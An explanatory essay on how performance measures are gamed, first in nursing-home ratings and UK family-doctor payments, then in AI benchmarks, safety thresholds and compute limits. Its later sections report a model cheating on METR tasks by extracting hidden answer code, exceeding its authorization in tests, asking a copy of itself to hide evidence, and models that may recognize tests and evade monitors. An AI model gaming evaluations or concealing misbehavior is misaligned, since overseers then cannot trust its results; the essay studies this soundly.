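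### Nursing homes that report on themselves

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much American nursing-home care, began giving homes one to five stars in 2008. State inspectors visit each home about once a year, and their findings determine its initial star rating. In the early years, homes supplied their own figures for the other two parts of the rating, staffing and residents' health. A five-star score in a self-reported part generally added a star to the overall rating, and a one-star score subtracted one. A home that inspectors gave three stars could therefore reach five through the figures it reported.

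Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, used records on 1,219 Californian nursing homes from 2009 to 2013 to estimate how many inflated their ratings. Homes with three stars made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, while homes with five made $16.88. Homes with more to gain were more likely to add stars through their own reports. Part of this link comes from how the researchers calculated each home's incentive, which depended on how far its rating could still rise. A home with five stars from inspectors therefore had no calculated incentive and no stars left to add.

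Next they checked whether the added stars reflected better care. Self-reported stars had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the same year's inspection stars, and a slightly negative one with the following year's. They also compared complaints to California's health department. Among homes with five stars overall, those that also had five from inspectors averaged 2.4 complaints, while those that had climbed from three inspection stars averaged 4.1. That was nearly as many as the 4.6 at homes that stayed at three. But complaints aren't a fully independent check, since complaint investigations feed into the inspection rating. A simple count also gives a complaint about cleaning the same weight as one about a medical error.

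They also estimated how much inflation there was. They classed 1,345 yearly records as honest because the home had gained no stars from its own reports and had drawn fewer complaints than was typical for its self-reported ratings. From these records they worked out how size, ownership and other characteristics normally relate to a home's stars, then predicted the highest plausible rating for each of the other 3,033 records. The actual rating was higher than that in 184 cases, or 6%. With 90% confidence intervals instead of 95%, the number rose to 379, or 12.5%. *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*, an article in the trade outlet HealthExec, gives a range of 6% to 8.5% of homes for the journal version, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018).

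The estimate of how many homes cheated depends on the margin of error, and the true number could be lower than even the lowest figure. The "honest" group contains only homes that gained no stars, so a home that improved and truthfully reported it may look suspicious by comparison. The method will also miss a home that inflated its figures only a little. The study is stronger evidence that self-reported stars carried little information than it is of how many homes cheated.

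### Payroll records for staffing

Nursing homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, which they could sometimes predict. In April 2018 CMS began rating staffing from daily payroll records covering the whole year, which the Affordable Care Act of 2010 had required it to collect. According to KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'*, 7 in 10 homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports that the discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes.

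CMS discouraged comparing the payroll figures with the earlier self-reports, because the two methods covered different periods and counted nurses' hours differently. A trade association likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius, but the Harvard researcher David Grabowski thought the comparison worthwhile. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), he attributes the lower payroll figures both to the switch from self-reports and to homes bringing in extra staff around inspections. Payroll records make overstated staffing harder to hide, and because they cover the whole year, they also show staffing levels away from inspections.

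In July 2018 CMS used the new data to give 1,387 of 15,616 homes the lowest staffing rating because they had gone without registered nurses too often or couldn't prove otherwise, as KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked* reports. But CMS still awarded stars by comparing homes with one another, so many homes kept their stars even though their recorded staffing had fallen. The ratings also used averages, which hid low staffing at weekends. CMS made further changes in July 2022, described in *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*, but *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* finds that the agency's turnover measures miss a growing short-term workforce. All this evidence is about the accuracy of the figures and doesn't establish that residents received better care.

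Nursing homes still report residents' falls themselves. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked these reports against hospital bills, which homes don't control. Its staff identified 42,864 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 that had sent residents to the hospital with major injuries, then looked for each one in the home's own records (HHS OIG slides, 2026). Homes had left out 43% of them (HHS OIG, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025). The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls, so a family that chose a home for its low rate may have picked one that was bad at reporting them.

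### Inspections that come on schedule

Independent inspectors don't solve the problem if homes know roughly when to expect them. Inspections are officially unannounced, but 74% take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used the daily payroll data to study what homes did during inspections. On the peak day, nurses worked about 10 more hours in total than usual, and nursing assistants about 7 more. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients. Nearly all of these changes disappeared as soon as the inspectors left.

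The ratings were still useful for comparing homes. Because healthier patients may choose different homes, Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with those who lived closer to a low-rated one. They estimated that staying in a home with an above-median inspection rating lowered the death rate within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. If most homes temporarily improve by a similar amount for inspections, inspectors can still rank them but will overestimate how many meet a minimum standard.

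Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes also made less effort for months after an inspection, then worked harder as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die in the periods of low effort. The first small risk of an inspection increased effort more than further increases did, so spreading the same risk evenly over the year should raise average effort. In the paper's simulation, current inspections save 886 lives a year, and making their timing unpredictable would save 10% more lives without extra visits. However, some homes would wait longer between visits, leaving regulators with 2.7% less information in an average week. The simulation is based on homes' past behavior, and a real trial might give different results.

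### Patients whom doctors can leave out

In 2004 the UK began paying family doctors partly by results, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. It had well over a hundred indicators, such as the share of patients with high blood pressure who had it under control. Doctors could leave a patient out of the calculation for an indicator, which was called exception reporting. If a practice had 100 patients with high blood pressure and controlled it in 70, excluding eight of the other 30 would raise its rate from 70% to 76% (70 out of 92).

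There were good reasons to let doctors exclude some patients from the figures. They could exclude those who were terminally ill, refused treatment, ignored three invitations to attend, or were already taking as much of a drug as they could tolerate. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* explains that the rule was also meant to discourage doctors from selecting only healthy, uncomplicated patients. A doctor who can't exclude a difficult patient from the figures has a reason to keep that patient off the practice's list.

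Typical exclusion rates were low. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* reports a median below 6% after the first year. *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions* reports that, for the annual dementia review, a typical practice excluded about 8% of eligible patients. But a few practices can have very high rates even when the median is low. The scheme set no limit on exclusions, and *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* describes its outside inspections as incomplete and of unknown effectiveness.

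Researchers disagree about how much of this was gaming. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite work by Gravelle, Sutton and Ma as evidence that health service providers exploited the classification rules. *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* is more cautious and notes that an exclusion can reflect either gaming or good care. According to the review *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, doctors were slightly more likely to exclude older, poorer and sicker patients, and excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. Doctors who were gaming would exclude such patients because they are hard to treat, but honest doctors would also exclude many of them.

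Some practices later opted out of the scheme, and *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* found that they tended to exclude fewer patients. That would make sense if payment encouraged exclusions, but these practices had chosen to leave and may have differed in other ways. The data also couldn't show whether individual exclusions were justified. To find out, a second doctor would have to read the records of a random sample of excluded patients.

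Researchers can avoid the problem by counting excluded patients in the total, as *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* does. A payment scheme that did the same would penalize doctors for respecting a patient's refusal. A scheme could instead base payment on the rate that leaves excluded patients out, and publish both rates.

### Undisclosed weights

Bevan and Hood, who documented the gaming of England's hospital star ratings, argued in 2004 that the government should assess hospitals in a more random way. They compared this to an exam whose questions students haven't seen in advance, which gives them a reason to study the whole syllabus. Ederer and colleagues worked out when such randomness is a good idea.

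Ederer and colleagues model an employer who wants a worker to divide his effort fairly evenly between two tasks. Only the worker knows which task he finds easier. If the employer announces the weight given to each task, the worker can concentrate on whichever gives the best return. They propose that the employer instead announce two possible sets of weights, choose between them at random, and reveal the choice only after the work is done.

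Suppose a school has enough teaching time to gain 11 points in math or 10 in science, or to split the time and gain 5.5 in math and 5 in science. The table compares fixed weights of 2 for each subject with a coin toss that gives one subject a weight of 3 and the other 1.

| How the school uses its time | Credit with equal weights | Credit if math counts 3 | Credit if science counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
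| All on math | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| Split evenly | 21 | 21.5 | 20.5 |

When the school knows the weights, it teaches only math. With the coin toss, teaching only math still gives the higher average, 22 against 21, but the school could end up with 11. A cautious school will accept the slightly lower average to avoid that risk.

Hiding the weights depends on people disliking risk. A school that cares only about its average credit will still teach nothing but math. People who dislike risk also need more pay or other compensation to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that announced weights are better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier for him, if he isn't cautious enough to do both, or if balance matters little to the employer. Hidden weights do best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when he is very cautious and luck has little effect on the results.

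*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares pupils to drivers to examine when a predictable test is better. If police have too few patrols to cover every road, the small chance of a ticket may not slow anyone down. If they announce which stretch they will patrol, drivers will at least slow down there.

Suppose a course has ten topics, the test covers two, and a pupil values knowing a tested topic at 10 units. If the school keeps the topics secret, each has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 2 units on average. A pupil who can learn a topic for 1 unit of effort learns all ten, while one who needs 5 units learns none. If the school announces the two topics, both pupils learn only those two. Lazear favors announcing exact requirements for pupils who find learning hard and vaguer ones for more able pupils. The same reasoning suggests that a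 surprise test will do little to improve an organization that struggles to meet basic requirements.

### Fairness, due process and wasted preparation

Choosing criteria at random can give two equally good organizations different results. A hospital that is strong on infection control and weak on waiting times does well or badly depending on which of the two is chosen. Using the same criteria for everyone removes the suspicion of favoritism, but the results still depend partly on luck. Averaging over several years reduces the effect of luck, and so does using a bad result to trigger an inspection instead of a penalty.

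Secret rules also make it hard to prepare or to appeal. A regulator can meet much of this objection by publishing every standard that might count and the odds that each will. It can draw the standards at random before it sees any results, lodge the selection with an outside body and disclose it afterward, so that managers can check that it followed the rules. Random inspection dates raise fewer of these problems because only the date is secret. Hiding test questions, as some AI evaluators do, is also easier to defend than hiding the subject of the test.

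People will also prepare for things that nobody ends up checking, and whether that effort is wasted depends on whether the work is useful anyway. A nursing home that keeps enough staff all year has helped its residents even if no inspector comes. If it assembles files in case someone asks to see them, the effort is probably wasted. A regulator should therefore limit the pool of things it might check to work that is worth doing even if nobody checks it.

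### An audit sample and an alarm

No study has tested the following maintenance procedure as a whole, but each part addresses a failure described above. Before the year starts, the regulator should set the size of an audit sample and the rule for choosing cases. Someone outside the organizations should collect the data, and the sample should include people the organizations have excluded. Existing records can keep the cost down, as hospital bills did in the check on falls, although bills miss anyone who was never billed.

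The regulator then needs a rule for deciding when the gap between the official and audit results has grown too large. In an invented example, family doctors report the share of patients with controlled blood pressure, and independent nurses measure a new random sample of 1,000 patients each year.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' reports | 70% | 74% | 78% |
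| Nurses' audit | 66% | 67% | 68% |
| Gap, in points | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Growth in the gap since the first year | – | 3 | 6 |

A gap of 4 points in the first year needn't mean gaming, because the audit includes excluded patients. The growth of the gap is what matters, as in the school comparisons. Chance differences between two audit samples of this size have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so the regulator sets the alarm at twice that, or 4.2. The gap grows by 3 points a year, so the alarm goes off in the third year, when the total growth reaches 6 points. If the regulator had compared each year only with the one before, the alarm would never have gone off. With 400 patients in each sample, the regulator would have had to set the alarm at 6.6 points and would have missed the change too.

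A regulator that watches 20 independent pairs of measures this way has about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before any penalty.

The investigation can start with exclusions. If 67 patients in every 100 have their blood pressure under control, excluding 10 of the uncontrolled patients instead of 5 raises the reported rate from 71% to 74%, although nobody has received better treatment. A limit on exclusions makes this harder, but a strict cap would hurt practices with many terminally ill patients and might encourage others to use up their allowance. The regulator could instead count exclusions above the limit as failures unless an outside doctor approves them.

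### Revising and retiring measures

Changing the measures regularly gives people less time to learn how to game them, but it also makes results harder to compare over time. In April 2019, CMS changed how it calculated nursing homes' staffing stars. *Why is CMS emphasizing staffing more in the Five-Star ratings* (Kramer, 2019) found that the average staffing rating fell by 0.3 stars and the average for registered nurses by 0.5. A family that saw a home drop from four stars to three that spring couldn't tell from the rating whether the cause was fewer nurses or the new calculation.

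A regulator can calculate results under both the old and new rules for a year, to see how much of the change comes from the rules and adjust for it. The adjustment works for the average home but may be wrong for an individual one. Errors also build up with each revision. If each adjustment has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation for a comparison with the first year reaches 3 points after nine yearly revisions. Revising every three years would cut that to 1.7 points over the same nine years. The audit measure should stay the same throughout, so that there is one continuous record.

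Publishing the schedule for revisions gives organizations time to prepare and makes it harder for officials to change a measure just because the results are embarrassing. The regulator should also be able to close a serious loophole between revisions, as England's government did with the computing certificate.

A regulator can consider retiring a measure when nearly everyone passes it or when its results no longer agree with the audit. But people may stop doing the work once nobody rewards it. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* cites a study in which achievement fell by about 3% a year after incentives were removed. Part of such a fall may be in record-keeping, since payment can also lead doctors to record more of what they do, as it did under the British scheme. A regulator that keeps a retired measure in its audit sample can find out whether care has got worse and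 bring the measure back if it has.

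## How single scores and thresholds are gamed in AI evaluation

AI developers have many of the same reasons to game a number as schools and nursing homes do, but they don't always want the number to be high. A good benchmark score helps a company sell a model. A capability threshold, which a company writes into its own safety policy, determines when the company must add safeguards. A legal threshold, such as a limit on the amount of computing used in training, determines which models and companies a law covers.

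| Number | What depends on it | What the developer gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Sales, press coverage, investment | A high score |
| Safety-test result | Customers' trust, approval to release | Few failures |
| Test of a dangerous capability | Costly safeguards, delays | Often a low score |
| Training compute | Legal duties | Staying under the line, if that is cheap |

These incentives can conflict within one company. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Skill at breaking into computers is a reason to restrict a model, but it also impresses customers who want to defend their own systems.

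### Picking the best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that some companies tested many variants of a model privately and published only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic labs.

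Choosing the best score among several model variants inflates the result even when the variants are equally good, because the winner has usually been lucky. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

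The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, as Arena pointed out in its reply. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best score is exploiting luck. The margins reported for the two copies imply noise with a standard deviation of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 10 identical variants would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

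These figures are much smaller than the gain of about 100 points that testing 10 variants can produce in a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Elsewhere, the paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. New votes do shrink the gain. If the winner of 27 variants then receives as many new votes as it had before, the 22 points it gained by luck fall to 11.

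Private testing also lets companies find the variant that Arena's voters like best, and fresh votes don't remove this advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models, but that depends on whether the voters' preferences match what other users need. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

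Companies can also train their models on the leaderboard's questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. As with test-specific coaching in schools, it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

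Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, and Arena was defending its own business. But both sides agree that private testing took place, and they disagree mainly about how much it distorted the rankings. LMArena's September 2025 leaderboard policy allows any company to test several variants and marks a score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. It doesn't require companies to publish every result, which was the researchers' main recommendation, and it sets no fixed limit on the number of variants.

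A company can gain a different kind of advantage by paying for the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and announced its o3 model in 2024 with a high score on it. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, kept the funding secret until the announcement and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This shows a serious conflict of interest, though not that OpenAI broke the agreement.

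### Coding tests with wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a bug description and writes a fix, which the benchmark checks with tests the model can't see. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

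OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that could not solve any of them honestly could score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. But a model that had seen the answers could score higher. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible, worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the top score over those six months. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model used its knowledge of a later version of the software to identify a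 setting the tests required.

OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For at least some problems, each could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem text word for word. The problems and their solutions are public, so models can pick them up in training, which inflates scores even if nobody intends to cheat. OpenAI looked for flaws only in problems that o3 often failed, so the audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 have tests that are too easy to pass.

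In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An AI-assisted review judged 200 of the problems broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

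The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 problems. The lower count of broken problems leaves only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some broken problems have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, but there are only about 30 of these in the AI-assisted review and 69 in the engineers'. To pass the rest, the model must have met requirements that the instructions omitted or misstated, perhaps by guessing well or remembering the original fix. OpenAI found less memorization than in the older benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix.

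Replacing a leaked test with a new one therefore delayed the problem by only a few months. The two benchmarks also shared a weakness because they took their tasks automatically from projects whose bug reports and tests had been written for human collaborators.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

Even when the questions are sound, someone has to decide which answers count as correct. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarizes a model's ability as a "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours. To find the horizon, METR estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes an expert, then fits a curve to the model's results.

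In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

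| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

How an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and two successes by cheating. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts and 67% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the rule, the task could therefore be longer than the model's time horizon, equal to it or shorter.

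None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scorer, which matters to someone worried about hacking but not to someone who wants working software. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

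METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Comparisons with other models also depend on how cheating is counted. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating had counted as success, it would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6.

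The count also depends on detecting the cheating. METR uses automated searches and AI models to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. If a future model cheats more subtly, its time horizon will rise under the usual rule even if its skill at the tasks hasn't changed.

### How one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, originally used a simple harness that treats every company's models alike.

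In July 2026 OpenAI argued that this harness was holding its models back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing long records raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The complaint was reasonable, because OpenAI's own products use both settings and a test without them doesn't measure what customers will get.

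ARC Prize responded by testing GPT-6 Astra both ways on non-public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's settings, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six results for their harness. Reporting the best result makes little difference with OpenAI's settings, where all six are close together, but a large difference in the standard harness.

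ARC Prize says that the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. Both scores are legitimate, but they aren't comparable with each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. A fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, would have been 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

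ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. Others could do the same for any benchmark by describing the full set-up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the means of access, settings, tools and computing budget in a test's "operational context".

### Who decides that a model is dangerous

The leading developers have promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI uses two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases one. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

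Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains these rules, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the rules and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process. Outside testers such as METR can give an opinion but don't decide.

Neither level is a test score. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model had reached that level in cybersecurity, the company's first such finding. This meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit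 them without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked similarly in 2025, with Anthropic itself judging whether a model had crossed a threshold. That May, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Developers gain less from weak testing if they must add safeguards whenever they can't rule out a danger. Suppose a model is dangerous from a score of 50, and a quick test puts it at 40, give or take 20. A developer that needs safeguards only after proof of danger could release the model as it is, but one that has to rule out danger would need a more precise test or more safeguards. This works only if the developer is honest about how uncertain its test is.

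Nearing or crossing a capability threshold can be expensive for a developer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after Astra neared the Critical level adds about 20% to its computing costs. A developer could try to avoid such costs without falsifying anything, by testing a model with little reasoning effort, a plain harness and few attempts, then reporting the low score. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 17.5% in one set-up and 98% in another at the same level of effort, which suggests how much the choice of set-up could lower a score.

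There is no public evidence that a developer has done this, or has deliberately kept a model just below a capability threshold. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests the opposite. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that the company has paused internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But these are OpenAI's own accounts of its decisions, and gaming of this kind would be hard to detect from outside. Researchers found the bunching in New York's restaurant grades because they had hundreds of thousands of inspection scores. A developer releases only a few leading models a year, and a judgment that a model falls short of "High" doesn't produce a score that researchers could plot.

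OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. On November 30, 2026, it called for developers to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new level of capability, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI suggested combining perplexity, as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model, with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

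One advantage of perplexity is that developers already track it closely. But it depends on the text used, and a model does better on text it saw in training. A developer could also keep a model's perplexity above the threshold and then train it further on solving problems, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. This is an inference from how models are trained, and nobody has yet had a reason to game perplexity this way.

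### Lines drawn in computing power

Legislators have mostly set thresholds by the amount of computing used to train a model, rather than by tests of its abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's law applies its heaviest duties only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

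Training compute is easy to estimate in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

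A developer can therefore predict the number and stop training just short of the threshold, much as carmakers could aim for the next tenth of a mile per gallon because they knew roughly what the laboratory's fuel-economy test would show. The developer can make up for some of the lost training with better data, or by letting the finished model reason for longer over each answer, which doesn't count as training.

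It is unclear how many developers would want to stay below the threshold. The largest companies train their best models with far more than 10²⁵ operations, and falling behind their competitors would probably hurt them more than the legal duties. Smaller developers already near the threshold should be the most tempted, but there is no public evidence that any of them has stopped short on purpose. Under the European law, the European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model isn't one. California's law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold just by splitting the work into stages.

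### When the model recognizes the test

Schools may coach their pupils for an exam, but AI models sometimes do something very close to reading the marking scheme off the examiner's computer. The clearest measured case is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating in METR's tests changed the estimate from 11 hours to more than 270. Nobody at OpenAI had to game the result, because the model found the shortcuts itself during testing, although METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

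A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation, but didn't report how often this happened. In a less troubling example from the coding audit, GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behavior. Thinking about how an answer will be marked is sensible in an exam and isn't cheating. But if a model can tell a test from real work, its behavior in the test may be a poor guide to its behavior afterward.

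Nursing homes that bring in extra nurses when inspectors arrive look better than they usually are. A model that recognizes when it is being tested can create the same problem, and the effect could be much larger. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 10% of difficult real tasks, but recognizes 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it behaves as usual in the other 5%, it will exceed its instructions in only 0.5% of all tests. An evaluator who runs 100 tests would then have a 61% chance of seeing no violations.

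This makes very good safety results hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to do. OpenAI reported on Astra's launch page that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have learned to recognize this kind of situation, and the published percentages can't show which.

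METR had raised this possibility two months before the launch. GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

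A model's written reasoning offers some protection, as long as it reflects what the model is doing. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models to make that reasoning look better. Such training could teach models to hide their intentions. OpenAI now also tests how reliably its monitors can detect misbehavior from what a model writes and does. These checks depend on access that outsiders rarely have. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning only under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also says ordinary tests before release can't establish whether models are just getting better at evading the monitors, because that would take deep access to a developer's internal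 systems.

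## Designing an AI evaluation with several measures and levels

Researchers can train copies of the same AI model, some against a single measure and others against several, and compare the results, which they can't do with a school. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether several measures resist gaming better than one. They suggest that extra measures help, but much less than you would expect from their number.

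### When several models do the scoring

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. A common defense is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and a rule combines their scores.

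Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment to check whether the answers had improved. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and taking the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In the invented example below, the penalty is half the variance of the scores.

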